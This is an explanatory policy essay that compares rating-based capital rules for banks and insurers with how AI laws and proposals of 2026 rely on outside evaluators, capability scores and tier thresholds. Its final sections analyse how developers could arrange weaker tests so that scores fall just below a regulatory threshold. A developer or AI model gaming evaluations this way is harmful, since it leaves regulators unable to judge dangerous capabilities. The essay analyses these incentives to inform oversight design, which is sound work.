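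The requirement can rise quickly when borrowers fall behind. If a tenth of the company loans become 90 days overdue, K_A rises above 0.12 and the tranche covering losses from 8% to 12% needs $100 million of capital. The bank has to find that capital after the trouble has started, as it did when an agency downgraded its securities.

For ordinary mortgage securities, the formula would have required no more capital than ratings did when banks were buying them before 2008. In the earlier example, a bank securitised $1 billion of mortgages and sold $750 million of them as AAA, with the other 25% absorbing losses first. If each mortgage has a risk weight of 50%, the formula gives the large tranche the minimum weight of 20%, the same as Basel II gave it for its AAA rating. The result is the same if each mortgage has a weight of 100%. If the mortgages have a weight of 50% and a tenth of them then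 become 90 days overdue, the tranche's weight stays at 20%. If 30% become overdue, it rises to about 79%, counting the overdue mortgages at 100%.

The formula is much harsher on CDOs. Suppose a CDO consists entirely of tranches like the one with the 790% weight, so its K_G is 0.632. For a securitisation of other securitisations, the regulators set p at 1.5. A senior CDO tranche that covers losses from 25% to 100% then gets a risk weight of about 1,145%, so a $100 million holding needs $91.6 million of capital. Under Basel II, the same holding needed $1.6 million if it was rated AAA. The formula accounts for how thin the underlying tranches are, whereas the agencies' models took the ratings of those tranches as given. Under the formula, a bank trying to save capital would have had almost no reason to buy the worst investments of 2006 and 2007.

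In March 2026 the regulators proposed a slightly different version in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026). It would lower the minimum weight to 15% for ordinary securitisations, raise it to 100% for securitisations of other securitisations, and abolish the gross-up approach. It would leave p at 0.5. A 2023 proposal would have doubled p to 1, raising the weight in the first example from 790% to 984%.

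### Country scores from the OECD

For lending to foreign governments, American regulators replaced ratings with the OECD's country risk classes, which run from 0 to 7. Loans to a government in class 0 or 1 have a risk weight of 0%, and loans to one in class 7 have a risk weight of 150%. The OECD produces these scores to help governments price export credit. The countries it scores don't pay for them, so a finance ministry that dislikes its score can't respond by taking its business elsewhere.

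The OECD's scores are a flawed substitute for ratings of government debt because they mainly reflect the danger that a country will stop money from leaving, or that a war or other disaster will prevent payment. A government can let money move freely and still borrow more than it can repay. Soroushian quotes the OECD's warning that its scores are not sovereign risk classifications and should not be compared with the rating agencies' grades.

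Rich members of the OECD usually have no score, and the American rule gives their governments a weight of 0% unless they have recently defaulted. Basel I treated OECD governments the same way. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *U.S. Implementation of Basel II.5, Basel III* (2012) that this treatment understates a bank's risk if one of those governments becomes more likely to default. A rating agency could lower its grade in that case.

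### One weight for nearly every company

American regulators found no substitute for company ratings. Basel II sorted company bonds into four categories, while the American version of Basel III puts nearly all of them in one, with a risk weight of 100%. Soroushian describes this as a loss of detail.

However, most American banks never used the four categories. According to the Congressional Research Service, they still followed rules based on Basel I in 2012, which required capital of 8% for every commercial loan. Only the largest banks had moved to Basel II, and they had to use their own models. Regulators had proposed a ratings-based approach for other banks in 2008. A summary from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, lists weights of 20% for companies rated AAA or AA, 50% for A and 100% for BBB. Section 939A stopped American regulators from adopting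 this system, rather than removing one that banks already used.

In its report to Congress, the Federal Reserve warned that a single risk weight for a whole category encourages banks to hold the riskier assets in it. Basel I had the same problem, which ratings were supposed to solve. The Fed's stress tests now partly limit this at the largest American banks by estimating their losses in a severe recession, which can add to their capital requirements. Smaller banks do not face these tests.

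### Objections to the ban

The banking regulators asked for ideas in August 2010 and received about 25 letters from banks, trade associations, rating agencies and others. Many disliked the ban, which they expected to put American and foreign banks under different rules and, if nobody could find a workable alternative, to make capital requirements less sensitive to risk. Smaller banks wanted a simple method that would give two banks the same answer for the same bond.

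These wishes were hard to reconcile. A detailed analysis of every borrower would be sensitive to risk but too expensive for a small bank, while a simple rule would miss many differences between borrowers. The Federal Reserve could not do the work itself either, and told Congress that supervisors generally lacked the resources to rate individual assets regularly across hundreds of institutions. The same shortage had made ratings attractive to the Basel Committee before the crisis, and it persisted afterward.

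John Walsh, then acting head of the OCC, said the agency was talking to legislators about softening the law to allow a limited use of ratings, according to *OCC seeking change to rating ban in Dodd-Frank, reveals Walsh*. Congress left the ban in place.

The ban also delayed other reforms, because the Basel Committee was still writing ratings into its international standards. In January 2011 American regulators proposed their version of new Basel rules on trading risk, and that December they had to propose it again with alternatives to ratings. In 2012, two years after the Dodd-Frank Act, they proposed replacing ratings in the capital rules for the largest banks (Federal Register, *Regulatory Capital Rules*, 2012). They published the final capital rule in October 2013.

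Other countries chose a milder aim. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board published its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (CRA stands for credit rating agency). The principles objected to mechanistic reliance, in which a rating automatically triggers a requirement or a sale. They asked authorities to remove ratings from laws and rules wherever possible, and asked banks and investors to make their own credit assessments. But they recognised that ratings could still be useful, especially to smaller investors, and allowed time for the change. The principles did not bind national regulators the way section 939A bound American ones.

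The Basel Committee then proposed, in December 2014, to drop ratings altogether and set a company's risk weight from its revenue and its leverage (total assets divided by shareholders' equity). Weights would have run from 60% for a large company with little debt to 300% for one with negative equity, so a $100 million loan would have needed between $4.8 million and $24 million of capital.

A bank can find both numbers in a company's accounts without a rating agency. But they are poor guides to default when comparing companies in different industries. A water company with steady customers can safely carry much more debt than a mining company whose income depends on the price of copper. A profitable company that has spent heavily buying back its own shares can even have negative equity, which would have put it in the worst category. Accounting rules also differ between countries, so the same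 company might get different weights.

Many commenters told the Committee that removing ratings completely was unnecessary and undesirable. A year later it withdrew the idea and brought ratings back, with a duty for banks to check them. It adopted this approach in 2017. The Committee kept ratings mostly because the alternative was worse at ranking companies. Even critics of ratings usually concede that they rank companies fairly well.

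### The 2026 capital proposals

The March 2026 proposals would restore some distinction between companies without bringing back rating agencies' ratings. The largest banks would give a company a 65% risk weight if their internal systems rate it investment grade, and generally 100% otherwise. According to Mondaq, the regulators estimate that about 53% of the company lending on the very largest banks' balance sheets would qualify for the lower weight. That implies an average weight of roughly 81%.

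A bank could hold $2.8 million less capital if it classified a $100 million loan as investment grade. The proposal therefore includes safeguards, which the law firm Debevoise describes in *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). The bank must use its rating system for important business decisions. It must grade each borrower at least once a year, take new information into account, and not rely solely on outside assessments. People independent of the system must validate it every year, partly by comparing its grades with external information.

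Requiring the bank to use the same grades in its business is a sensible safeguard against inflating them, because a bank that exaggerates a borrower's quality to save capital may also charge that borrower too little interest. But the bank would also decide which of its grades count as investment grade. It could grade every borrower honestly and still set the cutoff too low, so the yearly comparison with outside evidence matters a lot. Public ratings are an obvious source of that evidence, so they could return as a check on the bank's judgement even though the rule could not refer to them.

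A 2023 proposal would have limited the 65% weight to certain companies with publicly listed securities. Pension funds and investment funds were among the critics, and the regulators dropped the listing requirement. It would have provided some safeguard, because a supervisor can easily check whether a company is listed and listed companies have to publish accounts, but it would also have penalised sound companies for staying private.

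For smaller banks, the regulators decided that an investment-grade test would be too much trouble. They proposed to cut the weight for all companies from 100% to 95%. They estimated that companies would average 85% under the large banks' method, then added about 10 percentage points for operational risks such as fraud and lawsuits. A smaller bank would need $7.6 million in capital for a $100 million loan to any company. Even if the average is right, the bank would not need less capital for a safer borrower. A smaller bank that wanted lower requirements for safer borrowers could choose to use the large banks' method.

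Bank lobbyists generally liked the direction of the reform. The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other trade groups urged the regulators to finish it quickly, with changes. The proposal would recognise certain guarantees only if the guarantor had issued investment-grade debt, and the groups wanted to require only that the guarantor itself be investment grade. That is reasonable for a sound company with no bonds outstanding, but it would remove a test that outsiders can observe, and the AIG case showed how badly a guarantee can fail. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expects a vote on the final rules by the end of 2026.

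### Insurers and the assessors their regulators hired

Unlike the banking regulators, American insurance regulators kept an outside assessor for mortgage securities but chose it themselves, so neither the issuer nor the insurer could shop for a better grade.

Mass downgrades had left insurers facing much higher capital requirements. In 2009 the NAIC hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate losses on residential mortgage securities, and in 2010 it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial ones. State regulators chose the economic scenarios each year, and the firms modelled how much each security would pay. Capital requirements for most other bonds still depended on ratings, which makes the change a natural experiment. If insurers began to treat mortgage securities differently from other bonds, the new rule is a likely reason.

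*Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) found no sign that the two firms exaggerated the quality of the securities, and found that the firms' estimates predicted losses well. One would hope for this result, since the firms' client had no interest in high grades.

But the regulators had also changed how an assessment turned into a capital requirement. The old rule assigned capital by rating. The new one compared a security's modelled value with its value in the insurer's accounts, and required very little capital if the insurer had already written the security down far enough.

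Suppose a mortgage security has a 90% chance of repaying $100 and a 10% chance of repaying only $50, so that on average it will repay $95. An insurer that carries it at $95 has already allowed for the average loss, so the new rule treated the security as very safe and required almost no capital for it. But if the security repays only $50, the insurer loses $45, and capital exists mainly to cover losses like this that are worse than expected.

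Becker and Opp calculated that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, compared with the $19.36 billion they would have needed under the old system. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, also found that the change reduced capital requirements, which made risky mortgage securities cheaper for insurers to hold.

In *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found that, in response, insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds. The difference was larger for insurers that were short of capital. Insurers also bought more of the new high-yield mortgage securities, crowding out other investors.

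The regulators have a fair defence. In 2009 the market for mortgage securities was in chaos, and a strict capital rule could have forced insurers to sell at prices far below what the securities would eventually pay. Some of insurers' extra willingness to hold downgraded securities was therefore probably healthy. Their purchases of new risky securities are harder to defend this way, because nobody was forcing them to buy.

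Capital fell because of the mapping, and regulators could have required a larger cushion for the same loss estimates. An honest assessor can't make up for a rule that requires too little in response to the assessment. Insurers had a lot to gain from a lenient mapping, so even when they could no longer influence the grade, they had reason to lobby over how much capital each grade would require.

Conflicts of interest can remain even when regulators hire the assessor. PIMCO and BlackRock manage money for clients who may own the same securities they assess, and their work for the regulators could give them useful private information. Soroushian recommended regular checks on the barriers between the two businesses. Since 2015 BlackRock has modelled both residential and commercial securities for the NAIC. With a single assessor, insurers cannot shop for a more favourable assessment, but a mistake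 in its model would affect every insurer's mortgage securities at once.

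## AI rules that rely on outside evaluators, and who pays the evaluators

State insurance regulators in the United States choose the firm that assesses insurers' mortgage securities. Under the AI laws and bills of 2026, the developer usually chooses its outside assessor and may pay it, as a borrower chooses and pays a rating agency. But no law yet uses a private evaluator's capability score to set the tier a developer is placed in by default. Lawmakers have mostly based tiers on computing power or money, and they want outside assessors for other work.

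### Scores, judgements and audits

Suppose a developer hires an outsider to examine a newly finished model. The outsider could give the model a set of biology problems and report that it solved 58% of them, which is a capability score. It could judge whether the developer's safeguards control the risk well enough. Or it could carry out a compliance audit, checking whether the developer kept the commitments in its published safety framework.

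A good result on one of these implies little about the others. A model that solves 95% of the biology problems may have excellent safeguards, and a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

Only the capability score closely resembles a rating that sets a risk weight. A regulator could publish a table of scores and duties in advance, then look up the duties for each new model from its score alone. A judgement on risk control is more like a bank supervisor's opinion of how well a bank is run, and it usually comes after another rule has determined which developers need examining. A compliance audit is closer to an accountant's work.

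### What sets the tiers

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, describes the two ways a model can qualify under Article 51. It can have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the European Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII.

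The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception.

Annex XIII lists benchmarks and evaluations among its criteria, along with the model's size, its training data and its number of business users. A test result can therefore help put a model in the higher tier. But the Commission weighs it alongside the other criteria, and no private evaluator's number has an automatic effect. The Commission could introduce a score without a new law. It can change the computing threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

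Like the categories in Basel I, computing power is attractive as a measure because it does not depend on anyone's opinion. A developer can also estimate it before training starts. But it is crude, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ a lot in capability if one had better data.

American lawmakers have used similar measures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies on computing power and revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925, adds spending on AI development. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

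| Tier | What puts a developer in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) |

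These thresholds also have cliffs. If a developer has enough revenue, it needs an IVO once it has spent $10.1 billion but not at $9.9 billion. But the requirement depends on the developer's accounts rather than on a grade, so the developer cannot shop around for a better one.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This limit is odd because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware. These let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power and money, which is, if anything, a reason to lower the thresholds.

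A private score could still acquire legal force indirectly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must explain in its framework which thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses third parties to assess whether a model will exceed them. The developer must also comply with its framework. If it commits there to extra security for any model that an outside evaluator scores at 60 or more in biology, a score of 61 would legally oblige it to provide that security, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to do so.

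However, the developer picked the threshold and the consequence, and it can revise both if it publishes a justification within 30 days. This is like letting a bank choose the risk weight for each credit rating. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the developer's discretion would depend heavily on how specific those requirements were.

### The nearest proposal to a score-based tier

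The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has published a method for classifying models by a single number. The work comes from outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro** has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
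- **GPQA-diamond** has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- **MATH-level-5** contains the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.
- **HumanEval** has short programming exercises.
- **SWE-bench Verified** asks the model to fix faults in real software. The proposal would use 50 of its 500 tasks.
- **MLE-bench** asks the model to do machine-learning engineering. The proposal would again use a subset.

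The worked example uses only the first four, with results for 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal components analysis. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They subtract the column's average from each entry and divide by a measure of the column's spread, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model.

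Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum, called the first principal component, serves as a measure of general ability. In the example it accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. Write a model's results as fractions between 0 and 1, with G for GPQA-diamond, P for MMLU-Pro, M for MATH-level-5 and H for HumanEval. The formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues obtain is then:

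score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

A point on GPQA-diamond counts most because models' scores on it are closer together. Once scores are adjusted for spread, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally. A plain average would probably rank the models in much the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend something close to a plain average if the regulator wants a method most people can understand.

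The formula does not determine where the line should go. The regulator picks a model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The example uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach that level:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (highest) | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
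| GPT-4o (threshold) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Mistral Large would have crossed the threshold with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or roughly three more correct answers out of 198.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the effect of small errors by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result. Only about 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models changed order. Errors that barely affect a ranking can still change the tier of a model close to a threshold. If the threshold stays fixed and the errors are independent, the same noise would push a model like Mistral Large over it about 35% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of one point would do so about 16% of the time.

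The error for DeepSeek-R1 was much larger. It was one of the strongest openly available models of early 2025, yet it ranked 31st of 33 because it repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their elicitation was broken here and that the data are only a proof of concept. But even without any cheating, the result would have put a leading model in the lowest tier. To save money, the proposal would also exempt any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro from the remaining tests, so DeepSeek-R1 would have taken only one benchmark.

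The regulator would update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum, and Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the best models. The threshold would rise because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model can therefore drop out of the tier after a competitor releases a better one, even if its abilities haven't changed and it could still help someone build a weapon.

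The proposal also has no private evaluator acting as a rating agency. Developers could run the benchmarks themselves, following detailed instructions from the regulator, so the method is closer to Basel's internal ratings than to its standardised approach. The regulator could keep some questions hidden, and developers could not train on the test questions. If the regulator got a substantially better result using the developer's stated methods, the regulator's result would take precedence.

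The regulator could probably afford to do all the testing itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Six benchmarks within those limits would cost at most $6,000 per model and take one person at most 18 days. Bank supervisors could not have examined every borrower themselves, but there are far fewer developers of advanced models than there were borrowers.

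Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI models for deception and related risks. Evaluators stand to gain from rules that require evaluations, but his role does little to discredit the proposal because public benchmarks run by developers or a regulator would bring Apollo hardly any business.

The more serious objection is that general ability is a poor measure of danger. In the companion study, Vanschoren argues that a capable model need not be risky and that a weaker one can still help with a cyberattack. He proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. Every model would get cheap capability tests, but only the stronger ones and those meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would get the expensive safety tests.

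A safety benchmark comes closer to what a credit rating is supposed to measure, which is the chance of something going wrong. But Vanschoren accepts that many of these benchmarks are immature and cover only some harms. He also wants red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but the results are much harder to reduce to a standard number.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

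The FRONTIER Act would create two jobs for outsiders, neither of which involves setting a tier. Every large developer would hire a compliance auditor each year. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

Banning fees that depend on an audit's result removes one of the incentives that inflated credit ratings, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

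Very large developers would also need an IVO, which must judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a harder question, and honest experts could easily disagree about the answer. The bill defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct by the model.

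The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires the developer to "retain" the IVO, so the developer would choose it from those that the Under Secretary has licensed. Presumably the developer would also pay the IVO, but the IVO provisions don't cover payment or forbid making it depend on the result. Strangely, the bill regulates the compliance auditor's fee more explicitly, though the IVO's opinion matters more. The Under Secretary could fill this gap through the regulations that the bill requires on IVOs' conflicts of interest and disclosure of their funding. An applicant for a licence must also demonstrate its independence from the AI industry.

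Unlike a borrower with an unwelcome rating, the developer would have little chance to hide a bad assessment. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will address any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

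But the developer could interview several IVOs before hiring one. The bill also sets no limit on how long an IVO may serve the same client and does not restrict the developer's power to replace it.

An IVO has a strong reason to be careful, since it would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Lawsuits would provide much less discipline, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them, but limiting lawsuits this much leaves discipline almost entirely to the Under Secretary.

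The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the market for IVOs, apparently because that market could turn out badly. The reports would cover how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps competitors out and how independent they are.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk auditing requirements on AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, this clause targets laws such as California's frontier transparency act and similar statutes in New York and Illinois.

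### California and Connecticut

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

An early version of SB 813 would have gone much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models as safe. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That presumption would have made the certificate a clear example of a regulatory licence.

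Legislators dropped the presumption. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a court to treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. Those rules must account for whether an IVO has the necessary experts and is free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result.

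The scope of an audit also narrowed. In a draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, an audit could test a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers only the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct these audits. Its independence rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bar auditors from assessing their own work and require people who worked on the matter for the developer to wait 12 months before auditing it. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.

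An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can apply the day after finishing. The auditor must give its report to the developer, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. A developer that commissioned several voluntary audits could therefore show its customers only the most favorable report.

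A California designation currently offers little benefit, since no duty depends on it. But the NRSRO label also began with a single rule and then spread, and future lawmakers would find a state list of approved AI assessors just as convenient to use. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

Connecticut's new AI law, SB 5, directs the state's Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot programme for independent verification, according to an analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The department may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A public policy institute will then evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. Starting with a pilot is sensible, since American regulators wrote ratings into their rules for decades before anyone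 studied the effects closely. But this pilot tests compliance checks, so it will provide little evidence about capability scores.

| Arrangement | What the outsider supplies | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Audit against the developer's framework | The developer | The developer may, but not by result |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Judgement on risk control | The developer, from a licensed list | The bill has no payment clause |
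| California IVO | Risk assessment or audit, both voluntary | The developer | The developer may, but not by result |
| Joint Research Centre proposal | A capability score, if the developer does not test itself | The regulator | Left open |

### How existing evaluators get money and access

The organisations most likely to fill these roles developed without any such laws, and few depend on fees as rating agencies do.

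METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, relies on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. For an investigation in 2026, it used roughly $400,000 of OpenAI credits. Credits don't pay salaries, so they make METR less dependent on developers than fees would. They are still worth a lot to a small organisation, and a developer can decline to renew them.

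Apollo Research started with philanthropic grants. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release and have published some of its findings alongside their own. Access before release is valuable in itself, because an evaluator that tests a model only after release cannot influence the decision to release it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a score close to what a tier would need. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch depends on grants and paid projects, including FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive result on the benchmark, and later conceded that it should have been more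 open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. There was no sign that OpenAI had trained its model on the problems, but outsiders had trusted the benchmark without knowing who had paid for it.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Britain put an initial £100 million into the body that became its AI Security Institute, and the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Neither has to please developers to earn a fee, but both have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so they too have needed developers' cooperation.

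The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, and would require the IVO to report any important limits on what it could see. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo would need a licence before serving as an IVO, and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether free credits or privileged access to a developer's models are compatible with independence from the industry.

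## Would AI capability scores drift the same way?

No law yet makes a developer's duties depend on a private evaluator's capability score, so nobody has seen how such scores behave under the pressure that inflated credit ratings. The argument for expecting trouble relies on the analogy with ratings and has five premises:

1. A high score is costly, because it puts the developer in a tier with more duties.
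2. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
3. The evaluator gets most of its income from a few developers.
4. The evaluator loses little if its score turns out to be wrong.
5. The regulator can't tell whether the score is right.

If all five are true, scores should drift in the developer's favour, which here means downwards. This can happen without anyone lying, because evaluators that tend to give low scores get more work, and the others either adjust or lose business.

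### Testing the premises

The cost of a high score depends mainly on whether it delays a release. Suppose the higher tier requires a security audit that costs $5 million, and the model will earn $200 million a month. If the audit runs alongside the developer's own testing, the developer pays only the $5 million, which is too little to risk a scandal over. If the audit holds up the release for two months, it also postpones $400 million of revenue and gives competitors time to release something better.

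Developers sometimes place their own models in categories with demanding requirements, even when no outsider forces them to. OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities are. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both of its November 2026 models belong in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity and its "High" category for biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. This is some evidence that developers don't always seek the lowest category. But OpenAI had also set the requirements for each category, so it knew what they were and could have changed them.

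The developer chooses the outside assessor under the main American bill, although some evaluators refuse the developer's money. Refusing fees helps less than it seems to, because the developer still controls access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator that gets a week with a model will usually find less than one that gets two months. The paper, whose many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, calls for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

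Dependence on a few clients is probably a bigger problem for AI evaluators than it was for the agencies that rated ordinary companies. Very few developers could meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for its top tier. If an evaluator earns all its income from three of them in equal shares, losing one reduces its income by a third. The market for mortgage securities, where a small number of investment banks brought in the deals, is a much closer comparison than the market for company bonds.

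Evaluators could reduce this dependence by finding other work, since companies that use AI also want independent tests of it. The big accountancy firms have begun to offer AI audits, but a large firm may have more to lose from one client than a small one. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, notes that the danger is especially acute when an auditor also sells consulting. A firm that earns $1 million from testing a developer's models and $50 million from advising that developer has a strong reason not to upset it.

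Some assessors are already fairly independent. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". However, although an organisation can review a developer's published evidence without much cooperation, it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

An evaluator's own losses from a bad score are hard to predict. Reputation disciplines evaluators only if people can see their failures, and people may never discover that a capability score was too low, since good safeguards or luck can prevent any harm. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes liability for harm caused by an approved system as almost entirely unresolved. Some legal scholars have wanted to hold financial gatekeepers such as rating agencies liable even without proof of fault (strict liability).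 Langenbucher argues against copying this for AI evaluators, whose rules and standards are still changing.

Evaluators have another motive for accuracy. Many of the people who test models for dangerous abilities took up the work because those abilities worry them, and they would consider it a professional success to find one that the developer had missed. Analysts at Moody's had no comparable motive to find bad mortgages. This may be the best reason to trust specialist evaluators' current scores, but it would be a weaker reason if the law required scores, because the requirement would attract firms with ordinary commercial motives and a developer could choose one of those.

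Unlike a bank supervisor, an AI regulator could cheaply repeat many of the assessments, so it could partly check a score. Repeating a test shows whether the evaluator reported the result honestly. But if the evaluator used poor settings, a regulator that copies them will get the same poor result.

Some tests are also hard to repeat. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that repeatable tests are very difficult for agents, which take long chains of actions in situations that nobody can list in advance. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often keep their questions secret so nobody can train on them or learn from them. Buck points out that readers of such a report must accept a conclusion without seeing some of the facts behind it.

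Most of the argument therefore still applies. The most doubtful parts are the claims that a high score burdens the developer and that the regulator can't check the score. But a developer doesn't simply want a low score, which makes AI quite different from banking.

### A low score for the regulator and a high one for customers

A company that borrows money wants everyone to think it is creditworthy, so commercial and regulatory pressures both push its credit rating upwards. An AI developer wants customers and investors to think its model is highly capable, but would like the regulator to think its capabilities are ordinary.

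Suppose one public score serves both purposes. The threshold is 60, the higher tier costs the developer $50 million a year, and each point adds $20 million a year in sales. The developer can lower the model's score to 59 by arranging a weaker test.

| True score | Points lost to reach 59 | Sales lost | Cost of the tier avoided | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | $20 million | $50 million | The low score |
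| 61 | 2 | $40 million | $50 million | The low score |
| 62 | 3 | $60 million | $50 million | The true score |
| 70 | 11 | $220 million | $50 million | The true score |

A developer whose model scores 70 does not want to understate its ability. Only developers whose models score within about 2.5 points of 59 do, because $50 million divided by $20 million is 2.5. Customers therefore unintentionally protect the regulator against large understatements.

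The protection depends on the numbers. If the higher tier delays a release and costs $400 million, a developer gains by giving up anything less than 20 points to avoid it, so even a developer whose model scores 70 would be better off with a 59. A lower score also loses the developer no sales if customers ignore the score or if the developer uses the model only internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover internal use partly because harm can occur even if outsiders never get access.

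Offsetting pressures don't make the score accurate. A developer whose model scores 70 would be happy with 75, but one whose model scores 57 would like 59 and not 60. Models would therefore probably cluster just under 60, much as Bernstein found a company in the 1930s trimming its bond issue to stay investment grade. A regulator concerned mainly with safety can tolerate exaggerated scores for models already in the higher tier, but its main problem is the models just below that tier.

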